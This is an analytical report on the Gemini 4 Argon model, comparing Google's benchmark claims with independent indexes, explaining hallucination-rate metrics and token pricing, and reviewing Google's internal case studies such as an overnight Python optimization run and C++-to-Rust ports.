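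Google's website includes Chartography, a test of reading specialist charts from the company Surge AI. Argon ranks first on it in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* listings, with 71.6% to Astra's 71.0%. Google doesn't list Surge AI's 60-task test of judgment in coding, on which Argon scored 16.1%.

Developers nearly always choose tests that suit their new model, and Google's later table for Carbon shows how much this can matter. Google chose these tests to present Carbon, but the table also includes Argon and the same three rivals. Excluding Carbon, Argon leads outright on five of the 16 tests for which it has a score, ties on one and trails on ten. It trails on several of the added tests, including OSWorld-2.1, which measures how well a model uses ordinary on-screen computer programs. Argon scored 74.7% on it, the lowest of the four, and Opus 5.5 scored 87.2%.

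Newer versions of two tests also changed the rankings. Argon had led Astra by 39.5% to 34.2% on Agents' Last Exam in September, but on version 1.1 it trailed by 69.0% to 73.1%. On version 2.2 of the Vals Index, Opus 5.5 moved a point ahead of Argon. Argon's leads on AutomationBench and GraphWalks did not change, so these are the strongest of Google's claims for the model, at least against those three rivals.

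Argon may also be better at benchmarks than at work, which no benchmark table can rule out. 字母榜 called it a 做题家, roughly a person who excels at exams, and relayed a press report that some Google employees who had tried the model thought its scores overstated its abilities. This is weak evidence, because the employees were anonymous and the report came out within an hour of the announcement. But a developer can raise a model's scores by training it on tasks that resemble the tests, even without seeing the answers, and Google's figures alone don't show how much of Argon's lead came from such training.

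## What independent tests found

Firms that test models but don't sell them can run every model themselves with the same harness and settings, which avoids the main weakness of Google's table. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI did this for Argon, and both placed it at or near the top in early October 2026. By late November it was sixth on the Vals Index and lower on Artificial Analysis' index. Stronger models had come out, and both firms had changed their tests. The test changes alone moved Argon down several places.

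### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

On 30 September, the day Google announced Argon, Artificial Analysis reported that the model scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests into one score. Argon was tested at high reasoning effort, its top setting. It tied with GPT-6 Astra at that model's top setting and finished one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, Artificial Analysis' page on the model, lists the same score and gives the index version as 4.3.2. Google had not yet released Argon to the public, so Artificial Analysis must have had early access, but it ran the tests itself.

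Gemini 4 Argon's score of 53 was a big improvement on Google's previous flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 30 on the same index. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41. Artificial Analysis attributed the gains to fewer hallucinations (confident wrong answers) and better performance as an agent.

Argon equaled Astra but ranked eighth of 223 entries on the model page. Artificial Analysis lists each reasoning setting of a model separately, so one strong rival can take several places. In its headline, it claimed only that Google was back among the top three laboratories.

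On 27 October, two weeks after Argon's general release, Artificial Analysis moved to version 5.0 of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the make-up of version 5.0.1, which has the same nine tests:

| Category (25% each) | Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce files for business projects that run over several weeks |
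| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Complete office processes across several applications |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Make changes to open-source programs |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Carry out complex jobs in a terminal |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carry out research workflows in a terminal |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems |
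| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answer factual questions from memory |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer very hard expert-written questions |

On version 5.0, Argon scored 50 and Astra 57, according to the table that Google DeepMind published for Carbon. The two had been tied four weeks earlier, and the gap is most likely due to the new mix of tests rather than any change in the models. Claude Fable 5.1 also shared the lead with Astra, at 53 each, when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3, but it scored 49 on version 5.0, eight points behind Astra.

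The new version dropped three tests, including one on reasoning over long documents, which was among Argon's clearest strengths in Google's table. It added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. Astra leads Argon by ten points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 15%, and that lead accounts for about 1.6 points of the seven-point gap between the two models.

AA-Briefcase probably held Argon back too. Each of its 91 tasks belongs to a simulated business project with thousands of source files, such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. The agent works offline for up to 500 steps and submits finished files. AI judges check these files against a list of requirements and also compare them with other models' files, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies to limit any bias a judge may have toward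 its own company's models, and converts the results into an Elo rating, like those used to rank chess players.

Artificial Analysis gave Argon a rating of 1483 in late October, compared with 1609 for Carbon and 1678 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On the usual Elo scale, Kimi's 195-point lead over Argon means it would win about three in four comparisons between them. Argon's weakness was mostly in presentation. The gains that Artificial Analysis reported for Carbon imply that Argon scored about 1551 for analysis but only 1305 for presentation. Users can partly fix the presentation themselves, which the automatic ranking doesn't take into account.

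Small gaps on the index mean little. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks and Terminal-Bench-Science has 70, so Argon's score on each has a standard error of up to about six points. At their weights in version 5.0.1, those two tests alone give the overall score a standard error of about one point. Argon's one-point leads over GPT-6.1 Sol at launch and over Fable 5.1 on version 5.0 were therefore little evidence that it was the better model. Astra's seven-point lead is much harder to explain by chance.

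### What the hallucination rate measures

The hallucination rates reported at Argon's launch were 15% for Argon and 54% for Astra. These rates do not measure the share of answers that were wrong.

They come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from six fields including law, health and software engineering. The model answers from memory and may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

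incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions that a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first has a rate of 15%, so it gives wrong answers to 60 of the other 400, or 6% of all the questions. The second has a rate of 54%, so it gives 216 wrong answers, or about 22% of all the questions. Both models are wrong less often than their rates seem to suggest, but the difference is still large, and anyone who can't check each answer would much prefer the first model.

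A very good model can have a high hallucination rate, and a weak model can have a low one if it declines to answer often enough. Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 1.1 of the test, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12% of the questions. That is about 57% of the 21% it failed to get right, which is its hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%.

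Argon's rate on version 1.1 is 4%, tied with Carbon at medium effort for the lowest of any model. This can't be compared with the 15%, because Artificial Analysis had cut the set to 3,000 questions and removed those that had become too easy to distinguish between models. The firm keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost the same, so memorized answers to the public ones are unlikely to explain much.

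When Argon lacks an answer, it is evidently unusually likely to say so. Accuracy is the better measure of its knowledge. The test provides no documents or search tool, so it is only indirect evidence of whether Argon would misreport a contract it was asked to read.

In version 5.0.1 of the index, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the total score and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Argon's hallucination rate of 4% earns it 4.8 of the 5 points for avoiding hallucination, while Fable 5.2, the strongest model on the index, gets a little over 2. Argon's caution therefore gains it nearly three points on Fable, but it still trails by a wide margin overall.

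### The Vals Index

Vals AI builds its index from eight tests of professional work. Six are private, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the questions, deliberately or not. This matters for Argon because some suspect it does better at benchmarks than at work.

Argon scored 68.90% at launch, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.04%. The Stochastic Parrot treated this as the only headline claim in Google's launch post that an outsider had checked. According to the dates in the index's version history, the result is from version 2.1, which Vals AI released on 25 September and replaced on 19 October.

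Argon has since lost that lead. Version 2.2 of Vals AI's *Vals Index*, updated on 25 November, ranks Argon sixth with 67.37% and Sonnet 5.5 second with 69.45%. The index averages the tests within each of four sectors, then weights the sectors by their share of the US economy. The sector scores below are averages of Vals AI's published test scores.

| Model | Finance (52%) | Coding (37%) | Law (8%) | Tax (3%) | Vals Index v2.2, 25 November |
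|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.5 | 78.2 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 70.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.6 | 77.5 | 29.3 | 42.0 | 69.45 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 72.6 | 72.5 | 38.0 | 54.9 | 69.23 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 71.9 | 73.0 | 36.7 | 51.8 | 68.83 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 29.9 | 44.5 | 68.70 |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 71.3 | 69.1 | 41.0 | 49.2 | 67.37 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.4 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 24.3 | 66.36 |
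| GPT-6 Astra | 66.6 | 71.7 | 23.3 | 20.7 | 63.55 |

Argon has the highest law score of the 15 models for which Vals AI gives a breakdown, but law is only 8% of the index. Its coding score is the lowest in this table, and coding is 37% of the index. Finance makes up more than half of the index, but the leading models' finance scores are very close.

If the four sectors counted equally, Google's four Gemini 4 models would take the first four places among those 15, with Argon third, and Fable 5.2 would fall from first to eighth. Equal weights would be no more correct than the current weighting by economic share, which Vals AI itself calls a "vast oversimplification". A law firm and a software company could both read the table correctly and choose different models.

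Vals scores can change even when the version number stays the same. Google's table for Carbon lists Argon at 69.2% on version 2.2, nearly two points higher than the figure on Vals AI's page in late November. Fable 5.2 and Carbon also fell by more than a point each between 16 and 25 November, from 71.31% and 70.45%. The most likely cause is a revised component, since the page now refers to a new version of Code Migration, a test in which models rewrite working programs in another language.

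Code Migration also adds a little uncertainty to the index because Vals AI, to save effort, scores models on only 60 of the benchmark's tasks. The result differs from the full score by 1.4 points on average, or about 0.2 points on the index. That is as large as the gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Neon, but much too small to explain Argon's place.

### Where outside results support Google's table

Independent tests support Google's figure for Argon on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Vals AI measured 57.6%, within half a point of both Google's figure and Artificial Analysis's. Astra's three scores are also within two points of each other.

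Opus 5.5's score is less certain. Google originally reported 66.4%, which seemed too high when Artificial Analysis measured 59.6%, but Vals AI measured 65.2%. Argon scores lower than Opus 5.5 in all three sets of results.

Independent results on legal work support Google's claim of a lead. On the newer version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark that Vals AI uses, Argon passed 27.1% of tasks, the most of any model with a published breakdown. Two versions of Muse Wonder, which Meta introduced only after Google had published its first table, came closest, at between 23% and 24%. Opus 5.5 passed 9.2% and Astra 7.1%. The support for office automation is indirect. Artificial Analysis runs a version of AutomationBench with 657 private tasks and gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks something it should have left alone. Carbon, which is based on Argon, ranked first on this version in October.

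Argon also did well on GDP.xlsx, a test that is not in Google's table. Models answer professional questions from large spreadsheet workbooks. Surge AI lists Argon first with 38.3%. Opus 5.5 follows with 30.3%, and Astra has 22.9%.

Two of Google's narrower claims no longer hold on newer versions of the tests. Google's table showed Argon about 6.5 points ahead of its nearest rival on Finance Agent v2. On version 2.1, Opus 5.5 is level with Argon, at 67.8% to 67.7%, and Fable 5.2 is ahead of both. Argon also had a small lead over Opus 5.5 on Vibe Code Bench, but it trails by about three points on version 1.1. Google may have reported the older results accurately, but those leads were on particular sets of tasks and disappeared after modest revisions.

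How a model compares with its rivals can depend heavily on the task, even within one profession such as tax. Vals AI asks research questions about US corporate tax and expects answers to cite authorities. Argon scored 49.2%, well ahead of every model from outside Google that has a published breakdown. Surge AI tests agents on tax work, and all the models scored very low. Argon scored 3.2%, well behind the leading model's 10.8%.

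### Why the two indexes disagree

Astra is seven points ahead of Argon on version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' index, but Argon was almost four points ahead of Astra on the Vals Index in late November. Argon was also a point ahead there of Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranks second in the world.

Most of this comes from how the two indices are weighted. Half of Artificial Analysis' index is coding and science, where OpenAI's models are strong, while the Vals Index has no science. Compared with GPT-6.2 Astra on the Vals Index, Argon loses 2.2 points in coding but gains 3.2 from finance, law and tax combined. The two firms average different kinds of work, so neither has made a mistake, but Argon's performance is more uneven than its overall scores suggest.

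Both indexes also leave a lot untested. Argon's output per task on Artificial Analysis' index was far below its million-token limit, so the result is weak evidence of how it handles very long responses. A high place on the Vals Index is also weak evidence of how Argon would do on some of the best-known outside tests, which measure other abilities. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of job a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. ARC-AGI-3 gives models unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, and FrontierMath uses very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Arena asks members of the public which of two anonymous answers they prefer, whereas AA-Briefcase uses AI judges for its comparisons.

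Epoch AI, a research institute, tries to reduce the effect of which tests are chosen by combining results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Close scores are hard to tell apart on this scale too. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, each with a margin of about three points either way. Argon did not set a record on the index. GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*.

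### Argon's position by December 2026

Carbon overtook Argon on Artificial Analysis' index on 28 October, scoring 59 on version 5.0 to Argon's 50. It led the index, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 58, for less than two weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and three settings of that model placed above Carbon in the version 5.0.1 ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*. Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that setting's score as 65.

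On 17 November, Artificial Analysis announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken second place. A day later it reported that Neon was slightly better than Carbon. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) ranked Neon third.

At least six models therefore rank above Argon on the current series of the index: Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Neon, Carbon, Opus 5.5 and the original GPT-6 Astra. Two of the six are Google's. Argon has held up better on the Vals Index, where it is sixth, 2.7 points behind first place. Constantin reported on 19 November that Neon was replacing Argon in the Gemini app.

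## Who could use Argon and what it costs

Google opened Argon in stages. Its own employees had the model before Google announced it on 30 September. Google's Fairwind Program began giving vetted cyber defenders access that day. On 13 October, Google opened Argon to paying developers and businesses, and to subscribers on two consumer plans, Google AI Pro and Google AI Ultra. *Gemini 4 Argon Rolls Out in Canada* (Quintet, 2026) described that release as worldwide.

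### Subscriptions and free access

*Gemini 4 Argon reaches Gemini app Pro and Ultra subscribers* (Riley, 2026) gave US prices of $19.99 a month for Pro and $99.99 or more for Ultra. Both plans included Argon in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google Search. Ultra had higher limits on Argon use, so a subscriber who kept reaching the Pro limit had to pay about five times as much to raise it. Google was still rolling the model out to some Pro subscribers on 13 October.

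At release, only Ultra subscribers could use Argon in Antigravity, Google's coding software, according to Radar Digital's *Google releases Gemini 4 Argon and announces API price increase* (2026). Riley mentioned only one regional limit, on the Gemini app's new tasks mode, which keeps working on a job while the user is away. Google offered that mode only in certain countries, whereas developers anywhere could use Argon through the API.

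Argon was not generally available for free. Faisal (2026) reported in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* that the Gemini API's free tier included neither Argon nor Carbon. The smaller Hydrogen was the only Gemini 4 flagship-style model developers could try for free. Google made an exception for researchers, allowing up to 10,000 scientists to apply for six months of free access to Antigravity's highest usage tier.

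According to its pricing page, Google uses content submitted by free-tier developers to improve its products, but does not use paid-tier content this way. Argon's API customers were all on the paid terms.

### Prices per token

Developers pay separate rates for input and output tokens, and reasoning counts as output. Google's introductory rates for Argon were $2 for a million tokens of input and $10 for a million of output, half the standard price. On 30 September, Google said the discount would last at least a month. When it later opened the model to everyone else, it set the end date as 30 November.

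Prices doubled at every service level on 1 December, as scheduled. Google Cloud's price list gave $4 and $20 as the rates from that date, and Google's release notes for the day, as republished by Releasebot, confirmed that they were in force.

| Price per million tokens | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To 30 November** | | | |
| Ordinary requests | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
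| Batch and Flex | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 |
| Priority | $3.60 | $0.18 | $18.00 |
| **From 1 December** | | | |
| Ordinary requests | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Batch and Flex | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Priority | $7.20 | $0.36 | $36.00 |

Cached input matters most for agents. A model keeps no memory from one request to the next, so an agent's harness has to resend the history of the job at every step. Google can store the results of processing the part that hasn't changed, and it charges 5% of the ordinary input price to reuse them on Argon, compared with 10% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

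Batch and Flex halve the price of work that can wait. With Batch, a developer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. Priority costs 80% more than an ordinary request and is meant for jobs that need a quick response.

Argon's rates are the same for prompts of any length, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026). The previous flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, costs $2 for input and $12 for output, rising to $4 and $18 for prompts longer than 200,000 tokens. At its introductory price, Argon never cost more per token than 3.1 Pro, and it cost about half as much on long prompts. At the standard price, Argon's input costs twice as much as 3.1 Pro's on short prompts and the same on long ones, while its output costs more on both.

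Google Cloud charges 10% more for requests that don't go through its global endpoint, which a company might need to avoid if its data has to stay in one region. Searching the web costs $14 per 1,000 queries after the first 5,000 each month, and one request to the model can set off several queries. Businesses that commit to a certain level of spending can get a discount.

The launch discount never applied to Argon Cyber Permissive, the version for Fairwind members. Its list price was $4 and $20, so the defenders who got the earliest access to Argon paid twice as much per token for this version as developers paid for the general version in October and November.

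### Two examples

The longest response Argon can write is about a million tokens, which costs a developer $10 at the introductory price and $20 at the standard price. The prompt adds at most about 20 cents, because it has to fit in what is left of the same million-token window. A month of Google AI Pro costs $19.99, about the same as one such response at the standard price.

A long response can also fail partway through. Google Cloud normally charges only for requests that succeed, but on 13 November it introduced an exception for Gemini 4 responses of more than 32,000 tokens. If one times out, the customer still pays for the tokens that can be retrieved. A response that breaks off after 900,000 tokens could cost $18 at the standard price, and the customer might have to pay again to finish the job.

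An agent's bill is quite different. Suppose that over a job with many steps, an agent sends 1 million tokens of new material and 4 million tokens of cached history, and writes 400,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and code.

| | Tokens | Introductory price | Standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 1,000,000 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Cached input | 4,000,000 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Output | 400,000 | $4.00 | $8.00 |
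| **Total** | 5,400,000 | **$6.40** | **$12.80** |

Output makes up about 7% of the tokens in this run but more than 60% of the cost. Caching also greatly reduces the cost. Without it, Google would charge the full input rate for the repeated history, and the run would cost $14 at the introductory price and $28 at the standard price.

The example assumes that all the repeated history qualifies for the cached rate, which requires the harness to leave the earlier part of the conversation unchanged. It also leaves out the cost of web searches and any fee for storing cached material. Google charges a storage fee on some models, such as $4.50 per million tokens per hour on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

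### Why a fifth of the price was not a fifth of the cost

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed its price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Argon's introductory price was exactly a fifth of Astra's for both. If both models used the same number of tokens, the agent run above would cost $6.40 with Argon and at least $34 with Astra.

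They don't use the same number. Artificial Analysis measured the cost of running both models on its Intelligence Index, where they scored the same. Argon cost $1.99 per task and Astra, at its top reasoning setting, cost $3.26, so Argon's cost was about 60% of Astra's rather than 20%.

The "cost per task" here is an average. For each test in the index, Artificial Analysis adds up the charges for fresh input, cached input, reasoning and answers, and divides by the number of tasks. It then weights the tests as it does for the overall score. Dividing the ratio of costs by the ratio of prices gives a rough measure of how much more Argon used:

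- Cost per task, Argon relative to Astra: $1.99 / $3.26 = 0.61
- Price per token, Argon relative to Astra: $2 / $10 = $10 / $50 = 0.20
- Implied usage, Argon relative to Astra: 0.61 / 0.20 = about 3

So Argon used roughly three times as many tokens per task as Astra, weighting each kind of token by its price. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the calculation assumes that all of Argon's prices were a fifth of Astra's. Cached input cost only a tenth as much ($0.10 against $1.00), and OpenAI also charges 25% extra for input that it stores in the cache, while Google had no such charge for Argon.

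Output accounts for only part of the difference. Argon wrote 62,000 tokens per task, 2.3 times Astra's 27,000. At launch prices, that output cost $0.62 for Argon and $1.35 for Astra, which leaves $1.37 and $1.91 for input. Since Argon's input price per token was at most a fifth of Astra's, it must have used at least 3.6 times as many input tokens. Argon probably took more steps per task, and each extra step means sending the history again. Bigger files or longer tool results in the context window would have the same effect.

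GPT-6.1 Sol had the same price per token as Argon at launch and almost the same score, but Argon cost 2.7 times as much per task, which puts Sol at about $0.74. A developer who compared only their price lists would have expected the bills to be about equal.

### What the standard price changes

At the standard price, the same tasks cost $3.98 with Argon, about 1.2 times as much as with Astra. Argon therefore went from cheaper than Astra to more expensive, although its price per token is still well under half of Astra's. The two would cost the same per task if Argon's price were about $3.28 for input and $16.40 for output.

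This assumes that Argon uses as many tokens as it did in September, and that OpenAI still charges Astra's launch price. It also compares Argon at its top setting, "high", with Astra at its top setting, "max". Ghanamma's *Gemini 4 Argon vs GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported Artificial Analysis' figures for both models at "high". Astra cost $1.73 per task, already less than Argon at the introductory price, and Argon wrote about five times as many output tokens.

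Which comparison is fairer depends on what the buyer wants. Companies can use the same name for quite different amounts of reasoning, so two models may differ in quality even at settings with the same name. For a buyer who needs a certain level of performance, it makes more sense to compare the models at settings where they get that same score. But a buyer who could accept slightly worse answers would want to know that Astra's cost fell by almost half at the lower setting.

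The results also depend on the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* shows the model costing $1.67 per task on an earlier version of the index. The price per token was the same, but harder or longer tests in the later version roughly doubled the cost. Figures for two models are comparable only if they come from the same version, and neither version is a forecast of what a particular company would pay.

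Argon's lower token price still helps with jobs that require a lot of reading and little reasoning. At launch prices, Astra would cost $8.25 to answer a question about an 800,000-token set of documents in 5,000 tokens. Argon would cost $3.70 at its standard price even if it wrote five times as much, because nearly all of the cost is for input and both models have to read the same documents. Ghanamma likewise concluded that long-document work still favored Argon after the price rise.

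### Rival prices in December

By the time Argon's price doubled, buyers had more alternatives, including three from Google.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | 1 December |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | $4.00 | $20.00 | 1 December |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $20.00 | 1 December |
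| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $15.00 | 1 December |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | At Argon's launch |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | 1 December |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | 30 November |

Neon costs 25% less per token than Argon and ranks higher on both the Artificial Analysis and Vals indexes. In its release notes, Google suggests Neon to Argon users who want faster responses and lower token spending. Claude Opus 5.5 now costs the same as Argon per token and did better on most coding tests. In early December, a law firm might still have had reason to pay for Argon, which led in legal work.

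For simpler coding jobs, 3.8 Flash may be better value than any of the larger Gemini models. It scored only about four points below Argon on DeepSWE, and the agent run above would cost $2.55 with Flash, compared with $12.80 with Argon at the standard price. But Flash's price is also introductory and will double on 1 January 2027.

These comparisons have the same weakness as the launch comparison between Argon and Astra: a model with lower prices may not be cheaper overall if it needs more steps. The safest way to choose is to run a sample of real jobs through each model and compare the bills. Developers who test agents this way can limit the cost of a runaway job, because Google has let them cap spending on each project since March 2026.

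Carbon will take over requests from Argon's remaining API users on 15 December. Their bills may go up again even without another price rise, because Carbon can use more tokens for reasoning. Google advises them to check their thinking level, output token cap and timeouts before then.

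## What Google reports from its own use

*Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that thousands of Google's employees were already using Argon when the company announced it. Google has published accounts of some of their projects, which are much larger than most benchmark tasks. They include an 11-hour run on a working program and the translation of an operating system's core into another programming language.

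These accounts are like case reports in medicine, each of which describes the treatment of a single patient. They can show that something happened, but not how often it happens. If 5,000 employees each gave Argon one large job and it did very well on 1% of them, Google would have 50 success stories to choose from, even if the other 4,950 jobs went badly.

Some of the best-known cases may not involve Argon at all.

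| Work | Model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a Python framework | Argon | About 40% less preparation time in long sessions |
| Rewriting a video decoder in Rust | Argon | 2.7 times the speed of an earlier Rust version |
| Moving the Zircon kernel to Rust | Argon | Under way at the end of September |
| Finding wasted memory in data centers | Argon | More than 300 tebibytes freed |
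| Robot demonstrations | Argon | Several tasks completed on video |
| Six mathematics papers, 25 November | "Gemini 4", version unspecified | Better bounds on six problems |
| Cohen–Lenstra proof, 2–3 December | An unreleased internal Gemini 4 | A conjecture from 1984 proved |

Riley also reported that Google's internal teams had a version of Argon without its cybersecurity restrictions. That version may refuse fewer requests than the one customers can buy, though this probably makes little difference for most of the jobs in the table.

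### An overnight run on 205,000 lines of Python

*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) gives the fullest account of any of these projects. All three work for Google Cloud, one of them in marketing, and they ran the test for Argon's launch. But they published their prompts, the faults in a first attempt, and the number of changes that reviewers rejected, which makes the case much more informative than a headline figure.

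The Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's open-source software for building agents, has about 205,000 lines of code in nearly 800 files. An agent built with ADK must do some preparation before it sends its first request to a model, which causes a delay. The team wanted Argon to make that delay unnoticeable but did not tell it where the delay came from.

In the first run, Argon had only a one-paragraph prompt. It wrote a script to measure speed within seven minutes, then spent 70 minutes measuring and reading before changing any of ADK's code. After about two hours it had found real causes of delay, and some of its code ended up in the final version. It had also made mistakes, running only 216 of the nearly 17,000 unit tests (small automatic checks of individual parts of a program), missing some unusual cases in its new copying code, and slightly changing a public data format.

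Weale and colleagues attribute these faults to Argon not knowing how the ADK team reviews code. That seems too generous for the data format, because the prompt included an instruction to leave ADK's public interface unchanged.

For the second run, the team added its written guidelines to the code repository and asked for a single pull request, a proposed set of changes for people to review. It also turned on a mode in Antigravity that preserves the original goal when the harness condenses a long job's history. Argon read 12 guideline files, measured four kinds of work, and ran for 11 hours without help. Three minutes before it finished, it found a bug in one of its own changes and reran all 16,892 tests.

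It proposed six improvements across 32 files. Reviewers accepted two and rejected four.

One of the accepted changes sped up how ADK loads conversations kept in memory. ADK had been copying the whole conversation at every step and then picking out the parts it needed. Argon made ADK pick out those parts first and copy only them, and it also wrote a faster copying method. This change cut preparation time by about 40% in long sessions. The other change stopped ADK from loading software for video streaming and web servers when an agent used neither, which made ADK's initial loading 21% faster.

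According to a summary attached to the post, Argon made ADK "40% faster in long sessions", but the figure covers only ADK's own work before the first request to a model. An agent usually spends far more time waiting for the model to respond, so users would notice a much smaller improvement. The time ADK spends on this work fell by about 40% after both 50 and 150 turns, so it still grows as a conversation gets longer.

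The code's maintainers accepted two of Argon's six proposals. All six had presumably passed the tests, so an automatic score might have counted the whole pull request as a success. This is one job, and a different team might have accepted more, but the rejection rate is the closest thing to a failure rate in Google's coding cases.

The 11 hours are machine time and exclude the time people spent writing the guidelines, studying what went wrong in the first run, and reviewing changes to 32 files. How much labor Argon saved depends on how long that work took and how long an experienced engineer would have needed to find the same two improvements. It's also unclear how much the guidelines, the longer run and the new mode each contributed to the better second result, since the team changed all three together.

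The code and prompts are public, so outsiders could test whether the result depended on Argon. They could give another company's model the same prompts and the version of ADK from before the changes, then ask the maintainers to judge its work in the same way.

### Moving C and C++ code to Rust

C and C++ are fast programming languages, but they let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch, and attackers exploit such errors. Rust is about as fast, and its compiler, the tool that turns code into a runnable program, rejects most code that could cause them. Programmers can switch off some of the checks by marking code "unsafe". Google has enormous amounts of C and C++ code, and translating it into Rust by hand is slow.

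The largest project Riley described is Zircon, the kernel of Google's Fuchsia operating system. A kernel is the central part of an operating system and shares out memory and processor time among other programs. Zircon has more than 800,000 lines of code. 新智元's *Gemini 4震撼发布，已实现RSI？* (2026) said in its headline that Google had already rewritten the kernel. But Riley listed it among the projects that teams were working on, and the Polish magazine iMagazine wrote that agents were still rewriting it. The project therefore shows that Google is willing to try Argon on a rewrite this large, but it isn't yet evidence that Argon can finish one.

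A kernel is also harder to check than most programs. It has to handle many programs running at once and hardware that responds at unpredictable times, so a translation can pass many tests and still fail occasionally in use.

Google has completed a smaller job on libgav1, its open-source decoder for AV1 video. A decoder turns a compressed video file back into pictures. The agents started from an earlier Rust version of libgav1 rather than the C++ original, and rewrote 32,000 lines of speed-critical code as safe Rust that the compiler could optimize by itself. Programmers often speed up such code with special processor instructions that handle many pixels at once, but adding these by hand can mean using unsafe passages or another language. If the compiler can generate the instructions itself, the code can be both fast and safe.

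According to Riley, the new version runs 2.7 times as fast as the earlier Rust version and produces the same video.

#### Why identical output is a strong check

The AV1 standard defines the exact value a decoder must produce for every pixel, whereas for most programs people have to decide what counts as a correct result. Ten seconds of high-definition video at 60 frames a second contains more than 1.2 billion pixels. A mistake in the arithmetic would very likely change some of them, and the error would often spread because a decoder builds many frames from earlier ones.

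Engineers can also compare two decoders in finer detail. Prossimo's *AV1 Decoder*, a plan from a nonprofit project for safer software, describes translating a different decoder from C to Rust. The plan was to check each small block of the picture against the C version as the program decoded it, so that a mismatch would point to the code that caused it.

Google has used a similar method on giflib, a program that reads and writes GIF images. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) described that project before Argon was announced. Differential fuzzing means giving the old and new programs huge numbers of strange or damaged files and looking for any difference in what they do. The new version was about as fast as the old one, but InfoQ reported that the translation still needed human oversight.

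Matching output is good evidence only for the videos the engineers tried. A decoder could handle every ordinary video correctly and still crash on a damaged file. A match also doesn't show that the new code will be easy to maintain, which was one of the ADK reviewers' concerns.

#### Why the baseline matters

The new decoder is 2.7 times as fast as an earlier Rust version, which may have been slow. Google's engineers can't tell from that speedup alone whether they can replace the C++ original without losing speed. If the C++ version decodes 100 frames a second, for example, the new decoder matches it only if the earlier Rust version managed at least 37 (100 / 2.7).

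Prossimo chose a harder comparison for rav1d, its Rust version of the decoder dav1d. Prossimo's *Porting C to Rust for a Fast and Safe AV1 Media Decoder* reports that dav1d has about 50,000 lines of C and 250,000 lines of assembly, which is code written for particular processors. The project kept the assembly and aimed to match dav1d's speed. Crane's *Optimizing rav1d, an AV1 Decoder in Rust* describes dav1d as the leading C decoder and measures the Rust version against it. Comparing the new libgav1 with dav1d would be more useful to anyone choosing a decoder.

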